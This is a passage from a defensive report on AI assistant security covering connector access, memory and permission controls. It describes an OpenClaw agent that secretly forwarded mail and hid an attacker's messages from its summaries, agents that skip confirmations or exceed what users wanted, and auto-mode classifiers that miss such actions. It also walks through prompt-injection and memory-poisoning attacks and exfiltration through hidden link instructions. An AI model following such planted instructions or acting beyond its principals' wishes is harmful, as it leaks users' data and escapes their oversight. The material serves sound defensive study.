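South notes that agents have no standard method for staying within this overlap. Finer-grained authorization systems, which decide access based on attributes of the person and the data, could help but are complicated to set up. A new member can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so in a company-wide channel, the finance chief's agent could use little beyond the staff handbook. Someone who joins later may also be able to read earlier answers that the agent wrote for a smaller group.

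Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent for Slack channels that has its own accounts in the connected services. An administrator chooses what those accounts can reach. Each private channel gets its own identity, while a workspace's public channels share one. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack and how to configure it* compares this arrangement to older workplace automations that use one set of credentials for everyone.

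This keeps the finance chief's login out of the channel. But if the channel's profile includes a code repository, a member who can't open that repository can still ask Claude to read it. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual and lets administrators match the profile to the least-privileged member. That amounts to working out by hand what access all the members share, and somebody has to redo it when the membership changes.

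Claude Tag has since restored limited personal access. A member can now let Claude use their own connectors for their requests in a channel, but not for other people's requests. The member chooses whether to review every result before Claude posts it or only those that an automatic check flags. The check looks for sensitive subjects such as pay, health and passwords, but Anthropic warns that the check does not verify whether others in the channel have the same access as the member. It would probably catch the salaries, but it could pass an ordinary-looking meeting note that only three directors may open.

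Administrators on the Enterprise plan can require review of every such result. The Team plan doesn't have this option, and neither plan has a setting that turns off personal connectors in channels. Anthropic limits scheduled routines in a channel to the channel's own access, so a monthly finance report running in the company's channel could not have used Mac's personal bank connection.

Grok Bot's shared agents can recreate South's example more directly. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* describes an option that lets a manager of a shared Bot give it their own logins. Everyone who uses the Bot then acts through that manager's account. The option is off by default, and a finance chief would have good reason not to enable it.

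### Keeping sources and sinks apart

The simplest remedy is separate sessions. The consultant can do market research in one and summarise client mail in another, so the research queries cannot contain anything from the inbox. The consultant then has to combine the results, which is a nuisance if the research depends on details in the mail.

Separate conversations can still share a session in this sense. Grok Bot keeps each Bot's conversation apart but lets the Bots share files, logins and apps. xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, updated about five weeks after the press reported Mac's case, says, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary."

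Claude Tag separates more, running each Slack thread in its own sandbox, an isolated working environment. Anthropic discards files left there when the thread becomes inactive. A checkpoint outside the sandbox blocks requests to sites that are not on an approved list. The defaults are worth checking, though, because a new environment can already reach a set of software-package and developer sites, according to Anthropic. Web searches don't pass through the checkpoint. Claude Tag also keeps a memory for each channel, so some information can pass between threads.

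Separate credentials would have prevented Mac's leak. xAI recommends a separate user account for work that needs its own computer and logins. A finance agent on an account connected to the bank but not to Slack cannot post to Slack, even if it confuses two names. However, the user must maintain a second account, and the agents can no longer pass work to one another, which xAI had made possible by having them share a computer. Grok Bot also lets a user connect two accounts for some apps and label them "work" and "personal", but every Bot can use both regardless of the label.

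Neither remedy helps the support desk, where a single task needs the tickets, the articles and a way to answer. Limiting which tools may run together would work better there. The administrator settings that PromptArmor lists for the main workplace AI products cover individual connectors, tools, roles and groups of users. None of them lets an administrator set a rule such as "no Zendesk replies in a session that can read Confluence". A company could give the two connectors to different staff roles, but that wouldn't work for support staff who need both. Claude Tag's channel profiles come closer, because an administrator chooses the connectors for each channel and can check the whole set for sources and sinks. Meta's Rule of Two applies a similar check to each session.

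Vendors have a reason to resist such limits. Anthropic reports from its own use of Claude Tag that each connected system makes the others more useful, because Claude can build one answer from a Slack thread, a document, a ticket and a database query. Anthropic sells the product, but the observation is plausible, and a ban on combining connectors would remove much of what people want from an assistant.

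Most of that benefit comes from reading several sources together, so a company can often restrict the sinks and still keep it. The consultant's assistant could search mail, files and the calendar in one session if it has no web access, no tool that sends or shares anything, and no connector run by an outsider. The consultant would then check who is in the channel and post the summary by hand.

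## Memory as private data and as a place to write

Keeping market research and client mail in separate sessions works only if nothing passes between them. Memory, the store of facts and past conversations that an assistant brings into later sessions, is meant to carry information from one session to another. If the assistant notes a client's plans while summarising mail on Monday, those plans may be in its context when the consultant starts a research session on Tuesday. Hostile text that it reads on Tuesday can also enter memory and affect how it handles the mail on Wednesday.

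### What the main assistants remember

Claude saves notes under separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version of the memory feature, which some Enterprise customers still have, writes a summary of past chats every 24 hours and adds it to each new conversation. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations and bring relevant passages into the current one. The search appears on screen as a tool call.

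ChatGPT draws on more sources, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The newer version continually updates a broad summary of the user, while the older one keeps a list of separate facts. ChatGPT looks for remembered details only when they seem likely to improve an answer.

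Microsoft 365 Copilot stores its memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature uses past chats and whichever Google apps the user connects, such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube.

| | Is memory on by default? | What can remain after the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Varies by plan and workspace; the newer version is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | A saved memory made from the chat |
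| Claude | On for personal plans, off for Team and Enterprise | The notes made from the chat |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | On | Saved memories made from the chat |
| Gemini Personal Intelligence | Off until the user opts in, then on for each new chat | The same fact in a connected app |

Syracuse University dates the arrival of Claude's memory on all plans to March 2026, so personal users have had it by default for less than a year. Users can read and edit Claude's notes in the settings. "Pause" keeps the notes but stops Claude from using them, and "reset" deletes them. ChatGPT shows a summary of its memory that may leave things out. Switching ChatGPT's memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user switches it back on.

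Companies have less control over Copilot's memory than over its chats. Microsoft states that administrators can turn memory off but cannot restrict what it saves, that their retention policies do not cover it, and that changes to it are not recorded in audit logs. A firm that deletes Copilot chats after three months may therefore keep facts from them indefinitely, although administrators can search and delete users' saved memories.

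Users seldom choose what goes into memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of real ChatGPT memories, found that ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of entries without a detected command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found a similar share, 95 per cent. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* identified commands by their wording, so it would have missed users who only hinted that they wanted something remembered, but most entries still came from ordinary conversation.

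Some of that conversation includes data from connectors, which stays in ChatGPT's past chats even after the consultant disconnects Gmail. The mail service's consent screen doesn't cover these copies because they are now part of the assistant's records.

### Stealing from a session with no connectors

An attacker can find data worth stealing even when an administrator has switched off every connector. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Oasis Security stole data from an ordinary Claude session that had no connectors.

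The attack combined three flaws. Anthropic's website redirected visitors to any address included in a link, so an attacker could buy a Google advertisement that displayed a genuine claude.com address but led elsewhere. The visitor landed on a new Claude chat with a request already typed in. The link also contained instructions inside HTML tags. The text box did not show these instructions, but Claude processed them when the visitor pressed Enter.

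Those instructions told Claude to search the user's past conversations, write what it found to a file and upload the file to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's code environment blocked most outside sites but, like Claude Cowork, allowed connections to Anthropic's servers. An attacker could ask for everything about a planned merger, or let Claude pick out whatever looked sensitive. Google's advertising tools can target particular email addresses, so the attacker could also choose the victims.

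Anthropic fixed the hidden-instruction flaw before Oasis published. Anthropic was still working on the other two flaws in May 2026, when Oasis last updated its write-up. Paul's attack through web links took the same kind of data from the same product a few months later.

Any session that can read memory has the private-data part of Willison's trifecta. A company that checks its connectors for sources and sinks should also check memory and past-chat search, even for staff who have no connectors.

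### What connected apps receive

Memory can also reach outside services when no attacker is involved. OpenAI states that connected apps receive only the information in each request ChatGPT sends, not a memory store or a continuing feed of what ChatGPT remembers. This limit means the operator of a restaurant app cannot browse the consultant's memories and learns nothing while ChatGPT isn't using the app.

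But the limit covers only how an app gets information, not what a request may contain. According to the same whitepaper, memory can help ChatGPT decide whether to call an app and how to word the request. OpenAI also says memory may shape web searches, for example by adding a dietary preference to a restaurant search. An app or search engine can therefore receive a fact that the user never mentioned in that session.

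Most people would want this for a restaurant search, but it is more awkward when the consultant asks a market-research connector about an industry and ChatGPT adds details of a client's plans from last month's chats. Rehberger's test of Deep Research showed that a search query can carry secrets from one connector to another, and remembered facts are in the same context. The connector's operator can also keep every request it receives and build its own record of the user. OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators turn memory off, which prevents this kind of leak but also removes the personalisation.

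### Writing to memory without a write permission

An assistant's memory is separate from the connected service, so a token that only allows reading mail doesn't stop the assistant from saving a note about its contents. An attacker can use this to spread an attack over several days. The hostile text arrives in one session, and the saved note can still influence the assistant in a later session, when it has access to private data or a way to send it, even though the original email is no longer in the context.

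Rehberger tested this on Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes an image ChatGPT made, with dark text on a black background and a puzzle whose solution was a set of facts about the user. Rehberger uploaded the image to a new account and asked Claude to "analyze this". Claude solved the puzzle and saved four false memories: that the user was called Neo, was 43, worked as an astronaut at NASA, and liked ice cream and cookies.

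The attack worked in 5 of 10 runs. In every run, Claude either detected a possible injection or questioned whether it should save the facts, so noticing the attack did not reliably prevent it. With ten runs and one image, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. Anthropic has since redesigned Claude's memory and released newer models.

The instructions for Claude's memory tool prohibited storing verbatim commands, such as one to fetch a certain address on every message. Rehberger found it harder to plant commands than facts. This protection is useful, but a false fact can do as much damage as a command if the assistant later uses it to decide whom to trust.

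### Companies that plant preferences

Ordinary businesses have already tried to write to the memory of people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) found such attempts in "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains a request to summarize the page followed by one to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

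Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one of the companies sold security products. A free software package makes the buttons easy to add, and its promoters advertise the technique as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

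Microsoft measured these companies' attempts to target real users, but gives no overall success rate. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

As with SearchLeak's pre-filled query, the planted request arrives in the user's own message, so defences that treat outside text as untrusted don't catch it. The effect may also be hard to notice. If the consultant later asks which invoicing software to buy, a biased recommendation looks much like an unbiased one.

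### Refused, then remembered

A model can recognise an attack, refuse it and still leave it in memory. *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* describes how Walsh discovered this by accident while testing the open-source agent system OpenClaw for the security firm IronCore Labs. Walsh set OpenClaw to summarise a mailbox every hour using GPT-5.4, then sent emails to that mailbox asking the agent to forward private messages.

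The direct attacks failed. OpenClaw marked email text as untrusted, and the model flagged many of the messages as suspicious, including an injection written as a poem. But the agent copied parts of the attacks into its daily memory files as reminders and to-do items, without the untrusted markers or the model's warnings. One copy was an open task to archive emails with attachments to the attacker's address.

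OpenClaw loaded the daily files only in certain sessions, which did not include the hourly mail job, but it loaded the long-term memory file in every session. An optional background process called "dreaming" reads the daily files every few days and moves recurring facts into the long-term file. Walsh therefore sent several emails, days apart, claiming that the attacker's address was the victim's own second account and counted as internal. After the third, the agent updated the long-term file itself, without waiting for the background process.

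From then on, the agent would follow instructions in emails from that address. In one email, the attacker told it to change the script that fetched the mail so that the script forwarded every new message, and to leave the attacker's emails out of the summaries. The agent did both, and the victim saw no sign of it.

This was one researcher's attack on one setup, with no reported success rate. Walsh needed the agent's logs, which an outside attacker would not have, to work out the final commands. The hourly summaries also showed the victim the earlier emails, which could have made them suspicious. The theft depended on OpenClaw's ability to edit its own scripts, so an assistant that can only read mail could have stored the false fact but not set up the forwarding. Walsh expects ChatGPT and Claude to have the same weakness but had not tested them.

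Deleting the emails would not have helped the victim, because the transcripts and daily files kept their contents. Cleaning the memory afterwards would not have been enough, because the altered script would have continued forwarding mail.

### Planted memories in controlled tests

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often such an attack gets a planted memory into the store, how often that memory is retrieved in a later session, and how often it then changes what the assistant does. They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, making 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or persona, and in 200 it concerned actions, such as where to upload exported files. One model wrote the hidden text and another criticised its failures until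 the researchers had a template that worked across many documents.

The table gives results for models that save their own memories through a tool. The last column gives results for the action memories, which were tested in a later task on a related subject with the memory already in context.

| Model | Preference stored | Action stored | Action memory affected a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
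| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The attack's success depended heavily on its refined wording. A simpler attack, which put the false preference in a fake customer review, worked less than 5 per cent of the time on the two GPT models and never on Sonnet. Success also depended on the product around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

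When the researchers combined all three stages, using a separate model to choose which memories to retrieve, planted preferences succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of related conversations and planted actions in 3 to 66 per cent of related tasks. On unrelated subjects, the rates were at most 1 per cent for preferences and 5 per cent for actions. A false rule about exported files will therefore rarely take effect until the consultant exports a file. This delay makes it hard to trace the harm to the document that caused it.

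The researchers also tried attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on each. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so this shows that the results carry over to real products, but it does not estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) examined in *MemoryDojo* how much an attack's success depends on the memory system. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, then let the agent continue with up to 60 sessions of ordinary work. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems, before they tuned the attack to each system.

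| Memory system | Instruction stored | Followed at once | Followed in at least one later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 25% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 23% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 24% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 21% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 23% | 39% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction nearly every time, but the agent followed it immediately in only about a quarter of runs. This fits Walsh's observation that refusing an instruction does not keep it out of memory. What happened after the instruction was stored depended mainly on retrieval. In one run, Graphiti kept the full text, but its searches returned only short facts that omitted the instruction. Tuning the attack raised the figures in the last column to between 30 and 71 per cent.

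These agents mostly started with empty memories, which favours the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) had described a similar problem in earlier research, in which attacks stored their text over 95 per cent of the time under idealised conditions. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent followed the planted instruction in no more than 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta. But in 45 per cent of runs with Memora, the agent still followed it at least once. An established user is probably safer in any one session, but has many sessions in which the instruction can resurface.

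*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared OpenClaw with another agent, Hermes, and concluded that agents which save and recall more freely to do better on long tasks are also easier to poison. *MemPoison* (2026) found that text from tools and other agents corrupted later answers more often than text typed by the user, which is a reason to treat the two differently when saving.

Memory can also mislead an agent without an attack. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user loses patience with an agent that asks for confirmation before a trivial operation, such as deleting an old to-do file, and tells it to stop asking. The agent writes a note about this. When the researchers gave agents their own notes in simulated high-stakes tasks where they should have checked first, the agents overgeneralised from the harmless exchange. For example, a consultant who once approved a calendar change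 without scrutiny may still want the agent to ask about payments.

### Recording where a memory came from

Walsh's attack succeeded because each copy dropped the information that the text had come from a stranger. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a firewall that stores each memory with its source, its level of trust and a history of how the system has transformed it. The agent can still use an untrusted memory as information, but not to authorise a risky action. *MemLineage* (2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each entry and records which earlier entries it came from, adding less than a millisecond per operation.

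The history alone may not be enough. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) lists three ways to disguise an untrusted source: the agent summarises the text, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker makes several sources appear to agree. Walsh's emails used the first and something close to the third. Such attacks got past existing defences up to 68 per cent of the time on eight frontier models. None succeeded when the software fixed each memory's authority when saving it, based on its original source. The agents could still do all their legitimate tasks.

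That result comes from the designers' own benchmark, but the approach has the advantage of not relying on a model to judge whether a sentence is true. It protects actions better than answers, since a false bank account number that lacks the authority to trigger a payment could still appear in the consultant's summary. The promotional links pose another problem, because the software would record the user as the source of a prompt that a link had filled in unless it also marked such prompts.

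Existing products offer weaker versions of this. ChatGPT can list the memories and files behind an answer, though the list may be incomplete. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini's label for answers that use saved information is sometimes wrong. Such lists help a user trace a strange answer, but only after the memory has affected it.

A simpler defence is to mark outside text and tell the model not to save memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of attempts to plant preferences to 3 per cent or less on four of the six models, even after they adapted the attack to the defence. The adapted attack still worked 26 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 56 per cent of the time on DeepSeek.

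### Asking, separating and forgetting

Walsh recommends holding new memories in a queue until the user approves them. The strongest argument for this is that a model cannot determine from the text whether an address belongs to the consultant, while the consultant knows immediately. Claude has a limited version of this, which leaves out sensitive topics such as health and religion unless the user opts in, and then shows a notice each time it saves one. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* presents this as a privacy control. It would not catch a false email address, which isn't a sensitive topic. Assistants save so much on their own that asking about every entry would soon become tiresome. Asking only when the assistant has read outside text during the session would mean fewer questions, and a larger share of them would matter.

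Separate memories limit how far both leaks and false facts can spread. Claude gives each project its own memory, and ChatGPT offers a project-only setting that blocks recall into and out of the project. The consultant could keep one project per client, so that research for one cannot draw on another's plans. Yang and colleagues found that when two kinds of work shared a memory, an instruction planted during one sometimes took effect during the other, though less often than within the same kind. Anthropic now shares Claude's memory between ordinary chat and Cowork tasks in the cloud. This saves users from repeating themselves, but a false fact picked up in a chat can now reach an agent that carries out work.

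Reading from memory and writing to it are separate risks, and a setting for a single chat may block only one of them. A user opening an unfamiliar document needs to prevent writing, while a user worried about data theft needs to prevent reading. A temporary chat in ChatGPT never creates memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before starting. Turning off Personal Intelligence for one Gemini chat stops Gemini from using past chats there, but Gemini can still use that chat to personalise later ones. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged, so it prevents neither reading nor writing.

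Expiry would limit how long a planted memory can do harm, but current products make little use of it. Copilot keeps saved memories until the user deletes them. Claude's older memory dropped details when the user deleted the conversation they came from, but the new one keeps its notes even after the conversation expires. Automatic deletion would also remove useful facts, and it might come too late to stop an attack like Walsh's, which took only days. Expiry would work better for memories from outside text. A product could discard those after a week unless the user confirmed them.

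The consultant doesn't need most of this for the weekly summary. The assistant needs the week's mail and perhaps a preferred format, and the consultant can put the format in a standing instruction. With memory off for that task, a hostile email can still distort this week's summary, but it has to arrive again to affect the next one.

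## Approval prompts and rules enforced in software

The consultant's firm can switch off web access and memory for the weekly summary because the task needs neither. But if the consultant wants the assistant to email the summary to a manager, the assistant needs an email tool, and the firm has to control how the assistant uses that tool. A person can approve each call to the tool, or a program outside the model can check each call against a rule.

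### When the assistant asks

On the strictest setting, an assistant asks the user before every tool call. More often, it asks only before write actions. On looser settings, it asks only before actions the product treats as sensitive, such as payments, or hardly asks at all. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that makes read-only tool calls on its own but needs approval for the rest.

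Allowing reads without approval keeps the assistant usable. The client summary might take a dozen searches, and a consultant who had to approve each one might as well search the mailbox by hand. Reads also leave nothing to undo. But a web fetch counts as a read and can send data to an outside server, so it would be safer to check all calls to such servers, even those that change nothing.

### What people approve

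*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Sixty-two per cent of users have also either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

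To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, so most testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and the consultant might check an email to a stranger more carefully than they checked the command.

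People seem to look more closely at plans than at individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about the plan's quality, but they at least suggest that people read the plans. This is a reason to ask for approval once for a whole task instead of at every step.

### Letting a classifier decide

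Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that must approve shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside tools. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder don't need its approval. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. This prevents a hostile email from giving the classifier instructions directly, and an agent misled by the email from persuading the classifier to approve an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

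In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

The classifier did less well on subtler cases. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, while blocking only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode let most risky actions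 through.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts worked against its newest models in auto mode. But the attacks' average success rate against those models was only 0.09 per cent without auto mode, so the test shows little about the classifier.

Auto mode is probably an improvement for someone who approves every prompt without reading it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for someone who reviews each action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. Anthropic's figures all come from coding, and a classifier may be worse at recognising an email that shouldn't go to a particular client than a command that deletes a database.

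### Rules about a tool's arguments

A program can apply a fixed rule the same way every time. The simplest kind of rule limits a tool's arguments, the values the model passes to it. For example, the firm could let the assistant send mail only to addresses in the firm's own domain. When the model calls the sending tool, the program checks every recipient and blocks the call if any address is outside that domain. The assistant can still send the summary to the manager, but it can't send it to an attacker's outside address, even if the model follows the hidden line in a client's email.

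Such rules need careful wording. This one has to cover copied recipients as well as the main one, and it fails if an internal mailing list includes outsiders. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates argument rules with a pattern meant to restrict a tool to one website. The pattern accepts any address that contains the site's name, so an attacker could get past it by adding that name to the end of an address on another site.

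Even a well-written domain rule is crude, because it stops the assistant from answering a client but lets it send one client's figures to any colleague. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 spending limit would let an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. To do better, the program needs a record of where each value came from or what the user asked for.

### Labels that follow the data

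Information-flow control attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The system checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Google DeepMind published another, CaMeL, the same year.

In FIDES, a value is either trusted or untrusted, and anything the software derives from an untrusted value is untrusted too. A second label lists the people who may read the value. Text that combines x and y may go only to people who could read both:

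readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the consultant asks the assistant to summarise the three latest client emails and send the summary to the manager. FIDES would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the request, which counts as trusted, and calls the mail tool.
2. The software labels the emails untrusted, stores them in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
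3. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. The quarantined model can read the emails but has no tools. The software stores its summary in another variable, also untrusted.
4. The planning model calls the sending tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable.
5. The policy checks that the decision to send and the recipient's address both come from trusted text. They do, so the software inserts the summary and sends the message.

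The hidden request for the invoices reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send them. FIDES and CaMeL both take this division between two models from a design Willison proposed in 2023.

The list of readers can be more restrictive than the user wants. If only the sender and the consultant may read each email, three emails from different clients have only the consultant as a common reader, so a strict policy would block sending the summary to the manager. Kolluri and colleagues therefore let a sending tool run either when every recipient is a permitted reader or when the decision to send comes from trusted text, such as the consultant's own instruction rather than a line in an email.

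Some tasks depend on the content of the emails. If the consultant wants a calendar entry for any meeting a client requests, the planning model needs to determine whether an email contains a request. FIDES lets it send the quarantined model a yes-or-no query and receive the answer, because a single bit is too small to hold an instruction. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it.

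CaMeL's planning model writes its whole plan as a short program before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the software then runs this program, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call. They add a check of the complete plan in advance, using rules such as

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

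Here AG means "at every point on every possible path through the plan", and a tainted value is one that depends on untrusted text. If some path would break the rule, the checker returns that path so the planning model can repair the plan before any tool runs. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

Labels could also have stopped Paul's attack on Claude, in which the model leaked memories by choosing among an attacker's links. In FIDES, if a model has private text in its context, every argument it writes for a tool call, including a web address it picks from a list, inherits that text's label. A policy that treats a web fetch as sending data to the site's owner would block the call.

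However, FIDES does not stop information from leaking through which tools the model calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would require banning almost all publicly visible actions once the assistant had read something confidential.

### How much work labels prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, or against the ordinary agent with labels and checks added, but the ordinary agent could then do much less of its normal work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

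| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Once the ordinary agent reads one untrusted message, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, so the policy blocks most further actions. FIDES avoids much of this by keeping the message out of the planning model's context. It did worse on the travel tasks because the policy allowed many travel tools to run even after untrusted input, and GPT-4o was not very good at working with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

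Many of the banking failures were intentional. Those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works.

The figure of zero successful attacks calls for some caution because AgentDojo's attacks are old. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own system on the Slack tasks and found that every model resisted all 105 attacks in both systems, even with policy enforcement switched off. The better evidence for these systems is that their rules make certain actions impossible.

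Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents exaggerates how much useful work is lost to protection. Researchers score an unprotected agent as if somebody approved all its consequential actions, but score a protected agent on what it finishes without approvals. Kolluri and colleagues instead let every agent ask for approval and counted the approvals needed across the tasks it completed. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals on average, one with labels needed 32.4 and FIDES needed 18.8, with similar completion rates.

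The Prudentia system gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. It completed 59 per cent of tasks without human approval, compared with 24 per cent for the ordinary agent.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains ten tasks, the consultant can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This saves effort, but a single click then authorizes much more. If the email also hides an instruction in white text on a white background, the consultant may vouch for it without seeing it.

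The approval counts also rest on the assumption that people reject harmful requests when prompted, but Anthropic's testers mostly did not. Fewer prompts should help, since people caught more harmful requests near the start of a session. Even so, a firm that wants to rely on labels should block the most dangerous calls in software.

### Authorising the task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system that authorises the exact operations a task requires. Suppose a user writes, "If my Citi balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." Both banks receive the request with the user's signature. A model at Chase that has no access to outside text translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then works out that the only transfer Chase should expect is a quarter of the Citi balance, sent to Citi, if that balance is over $1,000.

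When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a signature. Chase verifies the signature, calculates that a quarter of the balance is $300 and accepts a transfer of exactly that amount. If a hostile web page causes the agent to try to send $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user for approval first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth asked the user about all 634 calls, which the researchers count as stopping them. With the original task descriptions, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without questions to the user. The descriptions of the other 29 left out a value or referred the agent to another source, such as a file. When the descriptions were complete, all 100 tasks ran without questions. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average,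 depending on the model and type of task, and every participating service has to translate the task itself.

Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because OAuth's coarse scopes grant too much access even when a request is clear. They suggest that the agent fill in the missing details and show the user the complete task for confirmation. Since 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls, one confirmation per task would eliminate many prompts, and people seem to read plans more carefully than single requests. But if the agent has taken an attacker's address from a file, the user still has to notice the address in the plan.

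PAuth suits payments better than summaries. It treats model-written text as unpredictable, and an unpredictable value never matches, so sending the manager a new summary would probably need the consultant's approval. It also shows the full request to every service involved. If the consultant asks the assistant to pay a supplier and then email a client about a delay, the bank can read about the delay.

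Services would have to change their software to adopt PAuth. As an interim solution, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the ordinary OAuth token and passes on only the calls that match the task. The token would still permit any transfer, so the protection would depend on the intermediary.

### Rules about paths between tools

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what each program may do. It labels each tool as a whole by attributes such as whether the tool writes, how sensitive its operation is, and whether its output is personal or unreliable. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between tools and checks it for forbidden paths.

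One SEAgent rule blocks any path from unreliable outside text to a fairly sensitive write action, and another blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool. Either would probably stop the consultant's summary from reaching the manager. FIDES can allow this message because it checks separately where the recipient and the text came from, whereas these rules consider only which tools the information passed through.

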